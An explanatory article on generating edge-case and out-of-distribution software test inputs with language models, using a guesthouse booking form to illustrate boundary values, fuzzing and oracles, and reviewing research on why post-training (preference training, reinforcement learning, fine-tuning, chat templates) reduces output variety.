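# Generating edge-case and out-of-distribution test inputs with language models

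## What makes a test input an edge case or out of distribution?

Software testing means running a program on inputs and checking whether it responds correctly. Almost every program accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so testers have to choose which ones to test. They put much of their effort into edge cases, which are inputs at or beyond the limits of what a system is designed to handle, or rare combinations of permitted values. Faults tend to cluster at the extremes of the input range, as Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt note in *Understanding on the Edge* (2026).

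Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of these tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 178 publications on using them to test single functions, methods and classes, which is only one branch of this work. Whether the models produce good edge cases depends on what an edge case is and on how a model comes to produce one input rather than another.

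### The kinds of edge case

A small guesthouse's booking form might accept parties of 1 to 8 people and require a departure date later than the arrival date. Six kinds of input to this form are worth telling apart.

| Kind of input | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 people, 12 to 15 May 2027 | Well inside every limit |
| Boundary value | 0, 1, 8 or 9 people | Next to a limit, on one side or the other |
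| Extreme value | 3 billion people | Far past the limit, and too large for a standard 32-bit integer |
| Malformed | "tw0" people | Breaks the expected format |
| Contradictory | Arrival 15 May, departure 12 May | Each date is acceptable alone, but the two cannot hold together |
| Rare but valid | 8 people, 29 February to 1 March 2028 | Every value is permitted, but the combination seldom occurs |

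An edge case can be a valid input. The form should accept parties of 1 and 8, as well as the leap-day booking. *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB Foundation Level Syllabus* (Hamburg and Roman, 2025) distinguishes valid inputs from invalid ones, which the program should reject in a specified way, and from impossible ones, for which nobody needs to specify any behaviour. Whether an input is invalid or impossible depends on the design. A party size of −1 is invalid if guests type the number into a text box, but impossible if they pick it from a list, at least when they use the page as intended.

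### Partitions and boundaries

The classic way of finding boundary values starts from equivalence partitions, which are groups of inputs that the tester expects the program to treat alike. In theory, every test from a partition reveals the same defects, according to ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the introductory syllabus of an international body that certifies testers. Party sizes fall into three partitions: 0 is too small, 1 to 8 is acceptable, and 9 or more is too large. Tests with 0, 4 and 12 people would cover all three but miss the bug if a developer wrote "fewer than 8" where the rule allows 8.

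Boundary-value analysis closes that gap by testing the ends of each partition, here 0, 1, 8 and 9. Developers make more mistakes at these points, typically by setting a limit one step too high or too low, or by leaving it out. These four values can still miss a bug, such as code that rejects a large party only when the number is exactly 9 and so accepts a party of 10. A stricter version of the method also tests the next value on each side, here 2, 7 and 10. Hamburg and Roman worked through ten wrong ways of coding a minimum length of 6 characters for a login name. Lengths 5 and 6 exposed eight of them, and lengths 4 and 7 exposed the other two.

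Some limits appear only in the code, not in the requirements. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a program that must handle up to a million items. Its programmer decides to keep 100 or fewer in a fixed table and to allocate memory differently above that. Inputs of 99, 100 and 101 items are therefore worth testing, but only someone who has seen the code could know that.

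The method has to be extended for rules that relate two inputs. ISTQB's advanced syllabus, *CTAL TA Syllabus v4.0*, treats such a rule as a border in the space of input combinations and picks points on either side of it. For the guesthouse, these are a departure one day after arrival, which the form should accept, and a departure on the day of arrival, which it should reject. Other failures appear only when particular values occur together. The syllabus cites a study, which it calls limited, in which one or two interacting conditions caused about 97% of failures. On that evidence, testing pairs of values, such as a party of 8 with a leap day, can catch most of the failures that testing every combination would.

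*Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) points out that there is no clear and objective method for identifying partitions or the boundaries between them, so all of this takes judgment. Researchers also haven't settled how much the technique improves on simpler ones. According to *Boundary Value Exploration for Software Analysis* (2020), early studies questioned whether it beat random testing and later ones found that it could, but the 2022 paper still found no clear picture in the empirical work. One recent line of research replaces intuition with a measurement of how much the output changes between two inputs that are close together. This works for text as well as numbers. In one pair that Akbarova and colleagues used, an email address with a single dot in its first part is valid, but the same address with two dots in a row is not.

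### Fuzzing, oracles and differential testing

Fuzzing puts less thought into each input but tries many more of them. The term dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from a space that "protrudes" beyond the inputs the program expects. Some fuzzers alter existing inputs, for example by swapping characters in "12 May 2027", and others build new inputs from a formal description of the format.

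The NIST guidelines use dates to show how hard it is to generate inputs that are neither too random nor too restricted. Random characters hardly ever form a date, so the program rejects almost all of them at its first check, and the code after that check rarely runs. A fuzzer restricted to real days, real months and years within 20 of the present will pass the check. But it may never test the rule for century years, under which 2100 is not a leap year although it is divisible by 4.

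A test needs both an input and an oracle, which is a way to determine whether the program's response is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, call the oracle the difficult part, because for most real programs nobody knows the right answers in advance. The oracle is easy to supply for a party of 9, since the limit is written down, but someone has to work out the correct price of a stay that spans a leap day. Fuzzers usually use a very general oracle, such as whether the program crashed. A form that charges for one night when the guests stay two would pass that check.

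Differential testing avoids the need for a known correct answer by running the same input through several implementations and examining where they disagree. If one version of the form counts two nights from 28 February to 1 March 2028 and another counts one, the second has missed the leap day. A disagreement proves a fault only where the requirements fix a single answer, and requirements are most likely to have gaps for unusual inputs. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) claims that when implementations of one specification give different outputs, at least one of them must contain a bug, which is too strong for many edge cases. Two programs can return different outputs that are both permissible, or handle an unspecified input differently, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) observes. If a guest types a space before the 2, for example, one version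 may strip the space and accept the booking while another rejects it, and the guesthouse's rules don't specify which is correct.

### Out of which distribution?

"Out of distribution" is a term from machine learning. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs, and an out-of-distribution input is unlike those a system was built for or trained on. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* (2022), complain that researchers use the term for several different things, so people may believe they have solved a general problem when their progress holds only in limited cases. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the term according to the application. For most classifiers, it refers to new categories, such as birds for a system that sorts cats from dogs. For a game-playing system, it can mean any environment that differs from the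 one in training.

The booking form has at least three candidates for the reference: the bookings that past guests made, the written specification, and the training data of whichever language model is writing the tests. (A specification is strictly a set of permitted inputs, with no frequencies attached, but people often speak of it in the same way.) The three give different verdicts:

- A leap-day arrival is rare among past bookings and entirely within the specification. It is also thoroughly familiar to a language model, because programmers have written a great deal about leap years.
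- "2 adults", typed into the party field, may arrive every day from real guests. The specification excludes it, and to a language model it is ordinary English.
- If the guesthouse is in Addis Ababa, many guests may enter dates in the Ethiopian calendar, which has thirteen months. Such dates are common among these users and probably much scarcer in a model's training data.

Calling any of these inputs out of distribution is uninformative without naming the reference distribution. The choice of reference also depends on the purpose of the test. For random testing, ISTQB recommends drawing inputs in proportion to real use to validate that a system serves its users, but ignoring usage to verify that the code meets its specification.

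Training data is the hardest reference to define, because the largest models are trained on so much text that it is difficult to say what lies outside it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by using a small model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4. The stories should contain essentially no typing errors, so a misspelled word is out of distribution for that model, though it would not be for a model trained on the open web.

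### How a language model comes to write one input rather than another

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If *z* is the score of a token, its probability is

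p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between them and a higher one flattens them.

Suppose a model has to supply a party size for the booking form and, at T = 1, gives "2" a probability of 80%, "4" 19% and "0" 1%. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 95%, 5% and 0.015%, so the model almost never produces "0", the only boundary value of the three. At T = 2 they become about 63%, 30% and 7%. This makes "0" seven times as likely as at T = 1, but it is still the least likely, because temperature never changes the order of the candidates.

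A second common setting, top-p, removes the least probable options. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, which documents Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, the model adds up the options' probabilities, starting with the most probable, and drops the remaining options once the total reaches the chosen value. With top-p at 0.95 and temperature at 1, the zero in the example could never appear. The same page gives a maximum temperature of 1, so the flatter setting is not available on that service. Users cannot adjust these settings on some newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores both, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message stating that the model supports only the default temperature of 1.

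The probabilities themselves come from training. A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large body of it. Post-training then turns it into a tuned model, the kind that answers questions and follows instructions, and it usually combines several methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of requests paired with good answers.
- In preference training, people (or other models standing in for them) compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.
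- In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can verify, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Each method makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Researchers call it mode collapse when probability concentrates on a few answers even though many would be acceptable.

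### Varied inputs and unusual inputs

A varied set of test inputs can still lack edge cases. Suppose a generator for the booking form picks a party of 2 to 7 people, any arrival day in 2027, and a stay of 2 to 13 nights. It can produce 26,280 different bookings, but none has a party size at a limit, a malformed value or a departure before the arrival. Such tests have what testers call happy-path bias, meaning that they follow normal use and leave errors and exceptions unchecked. A set can also consist entirely of edge cases and have too little variety, as with five hundred bookings for 0 people, which add very little after the first few.

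A more varied set of inputs may therefore still contain no unusual ones, so a tester has to select for variety and unusualness separately. When choosing examples for three of the four functions in their study, Akbarova and colleagues first kept the 100 pairs of inputs that scored highest as boundaries, then picked the ten pairs that differed most from one another. Applying only the second step to the 26,280 bookings would return ten very different bookings, all of which the form was built to handle.

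## Why do tuned models favour typical outputs?

Tuned models inherit much of their leaning towards ordinary inputs from base models, which give a high probability to whatever is common in their training data. Ordinary bookings, for example, are far more common there than broken ones. The paper on the fuzzing tool FuzzGPT notes that models trained on ordinary programs likewise write ordinary programs. Post-training can strengthen this leaning, because raters may prefer familiar text even when it is no better, and because rewarding correct and helpful answers discourages anything that looks like a mistake.

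Models are less likely to produce unusual inputs of every kind because such inputs are rare in the training data. Raters' preference for familiar answers matters most when the answers are equally good, such as party sizes of 2 and 8, which the guesthouse's form should both accept. Rewards for correctness matter most for inputs such as "tw0", which looks like a typo to anyone who doesn't know it is a test.

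### A model of typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give an explicit account of how raters' taste could narrow a model's output. (The title refers to their remedy, a prompt that asks for several answers along with their probabilities.) They call this taste typicality bias and draw on findings from psychology, for example that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed text to be truer and better. They then write the reward that an answer *y* to a request *x* receives as

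r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives it, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to one request. The weight α measures the bias. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers earns the higher reward.

Preference training looks for the model π that maximises

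E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which keeps training from distorting the model too much. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the model's own answers. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how much it counts. The best π follows in four steps:

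1. Define a distribution π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solve this for r and put the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this as an exact identity. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.
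3. Replace r with the biased reward. The typicality term becomes exp((α / β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α / β. The noise multiplies every answer by the same factor, so it cancels.
4. Combine the two powers of π_ref.

The result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β.

Among answers with the same true usefulness, the exponential factor is constant, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes common answers more likely and rare ones less likely. This is equivalent to sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of 1/γ.

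### The HelpSteer measurement

*Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a collection of model answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness, to test whether α is positive. The researchers formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They calculated how probable each answer was under a base model, as an average per token, and estimated how well the difference within each pair predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

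The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When one answer was more typical than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, raising an even chance to about 59%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower values, 0.46 and 0.49.

The researchers also tested five smaller base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This evidence is weaker because the pairs were not matched for quality, and good answers may simply be more probable. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, so the pattern is not confined to human raters.

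The HelpSteer result has a milder version of the same problem. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. Some of the estimated bias could therefore reflect real differences in quality.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer and the researchers measured the average per token. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total. That would barely matter at β = 1, but developers often use much smaller values, and at β = 0.01 it would make γ about 1.3.

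### A worked example

The two measures are nearly the same for very short answers, so a party-size field is a convenient example. Suppose a base model has three candidates for the field: "2" with a probability of 0.90, "8" with 0.09 and "tw0" with 0.01. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, γ is 1.57. Raising the three probabilities to the power γ gives about 0.848, 0.0228 and 0.00072, and dividing each of these by their sum gives the new probabilities.

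Raters might also score "tw0" 2 reward units lower because it is malformed. Its share is then multiplied by exp(−2), or about 0.135, before the division.

| Candidate | Base model | Typicality bias only | Bias and a lower score for "tw0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | 90% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| "8" | 9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| "tw0" | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 1,200 | About 1 in 8,900 |

These numbers illustrate the formula and are not measurements of a real model. A tester who drew 100 inputs would have a 63% chance of seeing "tw0" at least once from the base model, an 8% chance after the bias alone and a 1% chance after the bias and the lower score together. The lower score alone would reduce the probability of "tw0" from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 730.

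The result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.1, the typicality bias alone would reduce "tw0" to roughly 1 in 12 trillion.

### Why the account fits lost variety better than missing malformed inputs

The argument that typicality bias causes mode collapse applies to answers of equal true quality. For example, "2" and "8" are both valid party sizes and differ only in familiarity, whereas "tw0" is malformed. In a footnote, *Verbalized Sampling* excludes nonsensical or erroneous responses on the grounds that a well-trained model is unlikely to produce them anyway. The argument therefore doesn't cover malformed test inputs, which are erroneous on purpose.

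For such inputs, the result depends mostly on r_true, which depends on the request. "tw0" is a bad answer to a request for a typical booking, but a good answer to a request for an input that should make the form show an error message, for which "2" is useless. For the second request, the formula would raise the probability of "tw0" if the raters judged it by what the request was for. It would lower that probability if the training data contained few such requests and the model mostly learned that mistakes receive lower ratings. The HelpSteer measurement doesn't show which of these happens, because it compares answers with equal correctness ratings.

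Typicality bias is therefore a good candidate explanation for why a model keeps generating the same few valid inputs, but it does much less to explain why a varied set of inputs might contain no invalid ones.

### Rewards without raters

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards often reduces variety, even though a program scores the outputs instead of human raters. This suggests that raters' typicality bias is not the only cause of lost variety. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent pattern in which a model becomes more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Later attempts add less when they repeat the first one's approach.

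GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the cause in the objective. They start from the same optimum as Zhang and colleagues, but without any assumption about raters. For two answers *a* and *b*, the optimum implies

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

Small differences in reward become very large differences in probability when β is low. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low value, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies the probability ratio by exp(10), or about 22,000.

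When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Equal rewards are common when answers can be checked, because every correct answer gets the same reward. If a checker accepts both "2" and "8" as valid party sizes and the reference model favours "2" by ten to one, a perfectly trained model will too, even if β is lowered.

On this view, a model can collapse even when its training works exactly as specified. The two accounts are compatible, and their effects compound in the exponent γ = 1 + α / β, where a weak penalty (small β) magnifies the raters' bias (α). But the objective can concentrate probability even without that bias, so fairer ratings would not fully solve the problem.

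Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at what happens during training. (The expected return is the average reward, with each outcome weighted by its probability.) In their simplified setting a model picks one outcome at a time, with no KL penalty. Each outcome has an advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Training changes the ratio between two outcomes at the rate

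d/dt log(p₁ / p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂,

where *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* its advantage. Each outcome's probability multiplies its own update, so common outcomes gain more.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer with 60% probability, another correct answer with 30%, and a wrong answer with 10%. Correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.1. Each update is this advantage multiplied by the answer's probability, which gives 0.06 for the first and 0.03 for the second. The gap between their probabilities therefore grows, although the second answer is just as good. A 2023 forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, blamed the update rule.

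Sinha and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that collapse is unavoidable even when rewards are equal. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and training changes nothing. The feedback loop only works if some outcomes earn less, because the better ones gain probability from them. The researchers did find the predicted collapse in a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, where GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, put most of the probability on one region despite an added bonus for randomness. The experiment isolates the effect well, but the task is much simpler than writing text.

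The two papers differ on equal rewards because of the KL penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the end point of training with the penalty, where it would keep equally good answers at their original ratio. Sinha and colleagues describe the path of training without it. In their view, the penalty counteracts collapse but needs careful tuning and does not remove the cause.

### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

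Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same formula as a proof that KL penalties prevent mode collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to write flawed steps in mathematical solutions and another to detect them, so they have good reason to want a range of errors. They show that if the starting model gives every output some probability, the optimum does too, because π* multiplies that probability by an exponential, which is always positive. They call this "avoidance of mode collapse".

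The proof is correct, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero. Juneja and colleagues use a penalty weight of 0.01. If two outputs are equally likely under the starting model and their expected rewards differ by 1, the proof's formula makes the better one exp(100) times as likely as the other, or about 3 × 10⁴³ times. Their training also includes a bonus for randomness with the same weight. This reduces the ratio to exp(50), or about 5 × 10²¹, which is still too large for anyone to ever draw the rarer output.

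In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group a model's solutions into strategies and prove the complementary result that a large enough reward gap relative to β puts almost all the probability on the best strategy, even if the reference model gives every strategy some probability. The gap can be small in absolute terms. With two strategies that start out equally likely and a β of 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.07 gives the better one 99.9% of the probability.

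Huang and colleagues trained models from two families using five recipes, two of which penalised moving away from a reference. Under all five, the models first improved and then abruptly lost accuracy. It also became increasingly hard to get the models to produce distinct ways of solving a problem when prompted for them.

A tester can only use outputs that appear within the number of draws they can run. In the worked example, "tw0" has a probability of 1 in 8,900, so it would take about 6,200 draws to have an even chance of appearing at least once. After tuning, "2" alone has a probability above 0.95, so a top-p setting of 0.95 would remove both "tw0" and "8".

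### Narrow fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce variety, even though it uses no rater comparisons or rewards. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute this to the fine-tuning data. The data is meant to teach a model how to answer, but it covers a limited range of subjects and ideas, and a model that imitates it closely learns that range too.

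Researchers asked base models and their tuned versions for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and measured how much the characters, settings, genres and other features varied. Variety increased with model size among base models but mostly decreased with size among tuned ones. In separate fine-tuning experiments, variety fell as models fitted the examples more closely, and it fell further when the researchers added more examples. These results fit the explanation that tuned models lose variety by matching a narrow dataset, which large models can do more exactly than small ones.

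Fine-tuning does not always make models favour typical outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to the same question match. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four tuned models tested initially had a typical match rate 1.6 to 2.9 times that of human respondents. After fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four came close to the human rate. For computer programs, the researchers measured structural similarity. Some models started out more varied than the human solutions and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level.

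In two studies, adding examples moved the model's outputs towards the variety of those examples. Springer and colleagues reduced variety by adding examples from a narrow set, while Skobelev and colleagues restored it by adding responses from a varied population. A model fine-tuned on people's test suites should likewise approach the variety of those suites. If the suites rarely include malformed dates, imitating them more closely would not add such cases.

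### Chat templates

The chat format can also narrow the range of what a model writes. Software usually wraps a request to a tuned model in a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends and where the assistant's answer should start. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared this template with the bare instruction in five tuned models on nine tasks, including commonsense questions, story completion and travel recommendations. The bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. One test requested 1,024 random news items in each format. The bare instruction produced stories about sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the template produced overwhelmingly science stories.

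Yun and colleagues suggest that a model learns to associate the template with the kind of answer it saw during fine-tuning. Several of their results fit this idea. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it. With the template, the model's probabilities were more concentrated from the first few tokens. Raising the temperature increased variety much less with the template than without it.

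Removing the template from a model that was tuned with it led to worse answers on a general test of response quality, so some of the extra variety may come from the model following instructions less well. A further experiment helps separate this from the effect of the template itself. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model twice on the same data, once with the template and once without any chat formatting. The version without it gave more varied output on eight of the nine tasks and also did better on the quality test. At least in that model, the template reduced variety and wasn't necessary for good answers.

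These measurements record differences in meaning or topic, so they bear on whether a model repeats itself, not on whether it writes malformed input.

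## How much variety do models lose in tuning, and at which stage?

Tuning can remove well over half of a base model's variety, and the stage that removes the most depends on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed one open model through its tuning, and the two fully tuned versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. Some of the lost variety was wrong answers, which most users don't want but a tester may.

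People have disagreed for years about which tuning stage causes the loss of variety. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by Janus, described the loss in an OpenAI model and attributed it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but OpenAI turned out not to have used RLHF on that model. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in that model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than under RLHF. Kirk and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Karouzos and colleagues, found that RLHF did reduce variety, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts.

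### One model at every stage

Most earlier work blamed a particular training method without separating it from the data that the method used. Karouzos and colleagues could partly separate the two because the Allen Institute for AI published its Olmo 3 models together with their training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They compared 13 versions with about 7 billion parameters each:

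- One is the base model.
- The Think line has three versions, one after each stage. Fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, each with a reasoning trace, which is the working that a model writes before its final answer. Preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards followed.
- The Instruct line also has three versions and went through the same three stages. Its fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources and had no reasoning traces.
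- The RL-Zero line has six versions. Each went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards or lengths of training.

The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and questions on which people hold different values. The researchers used up to 817 prompts per task and drew 16 answers to each, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed the reasoning traces before measuring variety, so the results describe only the final answers. The low temperature made the base model's answers about 11% less varied than its recommended settings would have, a small effect compared with the losses from tuning.

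### Four measures of variety

Each measure takes the 16 answers to one prompt and gives a single number, which the researchers then averaged over prompts.

- Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures wording. It counts the distinct sequences of one to five tokens in the answers and divides by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce. For each length the score is U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1) / V)^T)), where U is the number of distinct sequences, T the total number and V the size of the vocabulary.
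- Embedding distance measures meaning. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs, so identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones about 1.
- The Vendi score converts the same embeddings into an effective number of different answers. It equals exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16.
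- The inference score measures logical agreement. A classifier estimates whether one answer implies or contradicts another. The score is near 0 if the answers imply each other, 1 if they are neutral and above 1 if they mostly conflict.

Suppose a model writes messages from guests to the guesthouse. "We arrive on Friday evening" and "Expect us Friday night" mean nearly the same thing in different words. "We arrive on Friday" and "We arrive on Saturday" differ by one word and probably have similar embeddings, but they contradict each other, and the inference score is designed to detect such contradictions.

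None of the four measures shows whether a set contains an edge case. In a set of 15 identical bookings and one entirely unrelated booking, only 15 of the 120 pairs differ, so the embedding distance is 0.125 and the Vendi score is 1.26. A set of 16 bookings that all differ slightly, with every pair at a distance of 0.125, has the same embedding distance and a higher Vendi score of 1.97. The unrelated booking in the first set could still be the best test in either set.

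### Losses at each stage

The table gives the share of the base model's embedding distance that remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | 93% |

The Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety in fine-tuning, and the later stages made little difference overall. The Instruct line lost 38% in fine-tuning and another 23 percentage points in preference training. The average effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in both lines.

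The Instruct line's fine-tuning, however, started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model, so that step raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced variety when the examples came from two models and raised it when they came from a broader range of sources. This agrees with the earlier results of Springer and colleagues and of Skobelev and colleagues, in which fine-tuning moved a model's variety towards that of its examples. The comparison doesn't prove that the number of sources made the difference, because the Instruct data also left out the reasoning traces and added new kinds of task.

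On IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable constraints, and WildBench, a set of difficult user requests, the fine-tuned Instruct model's outputs were less varied than the fine-tuned Think model's. These results are exceptions to Karouzos and colleagues' claim that fine-tuning reduces variety more in the Think line on every task.

Preference training may have reduced variety so little in the Think line because fine-tuning had left little to remove. Its effect also differed greatly by task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, preference training raised the Instruct line's variety from 61% to 82% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 45%. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty lets a model again produce answers that earlier stages had suppressed. The evidence is mixed, since the same method raised variety by 4 points in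 the Think line and lowered it by 5 in the Instruct line.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety, but most of them improved little. On GSM8K, they solved between 50% and 61% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judging model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, but it preferred the fully tuned models' stories about 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models may have kept some of their variety because the training changed them so little.

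One RL-Zero model is an exception. After longer training on code, it solved about two-thirds of the HumanEval programming problems, while the base model solved fewer than a fifth. Its answers overall were slightly more varied than the base model's (0.44 against 0.41). But its correct solutions were less varied, with a distance of 0.07 between them, compared with 0.12 for the base model.

### More varied wording, narrower meaning

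On the story-writing task, the wording score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model can produce this pattern by telling much the same story in different words. The same could happen with test inputs. "A room for two from 12 to 15 May, please" and "Could my wife and I stay three nights from the twelfth of May?" share few words but lead to the same entries in the guesthouse's form. A tester who judged variety by wording would overestimate how much of the form the two requests exercise.

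The rise in the wording score may overstate the change, because the score pools all 16 answers, so a story that repeats its own phrases lowers it just as two similar stories do. Tuned models may therefore score higher partly because they repeat themselves less within a story. The pattern also doesn't hold on GSM8K or either program-writing task, where the Think model's answers became less varied in both wording and meaning.

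Logical variety fell less than embedding distance. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its embedding distance, but its inference score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Its answers still contradicted one another about as often as they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected different points of view or inconsistency.

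### Turning off the reasoning trace

The Think models write a reasoning trace before each answer, and that format might make the answers more alike. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty trace so that the models answered directly. They reported that variety did not recover on any task and concluded that the loss comes from what the models learned rather than the format.

That conclusion holds for most tasks but not for summaries. Without the trace, embedding distance on summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also rose from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news summaries and from 0.09 to 0.17 on another. On the other twelve tasks, the average distance was 0.118 with or without the trace.

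The extra variety in the summaries came with a large drop in quality. On the first set of news summaries, the judging model preferred the Think model's summary to a reference summary 98% of the time with the trace and 50% without it. First-attempt accuracy also fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. Suppressing the trace is therefore a poor way to get more varied answers from these models. The researchers also claim more broadly that changes made at the time of use are not enough on their own, but the experiment can't support this because it didn't test other such changes, such as a different prompt.

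### Removed errors and real narrowing

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, even if its correct answers differ from each other as much as before. To separate this effect from a narrowing of the correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the embedding distance between answers on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured it across all 16 answers to each prompt, then across only the correct ones for prompts with at least two. If both distances fall by the same amount, the whole loss is a narrowing of the correct answers, whereas if only the first falls, the loss comes from removed errors.

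The table applies this to the base model and the finished Instruct model. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short programming problems.

| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Real narrowing as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
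| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

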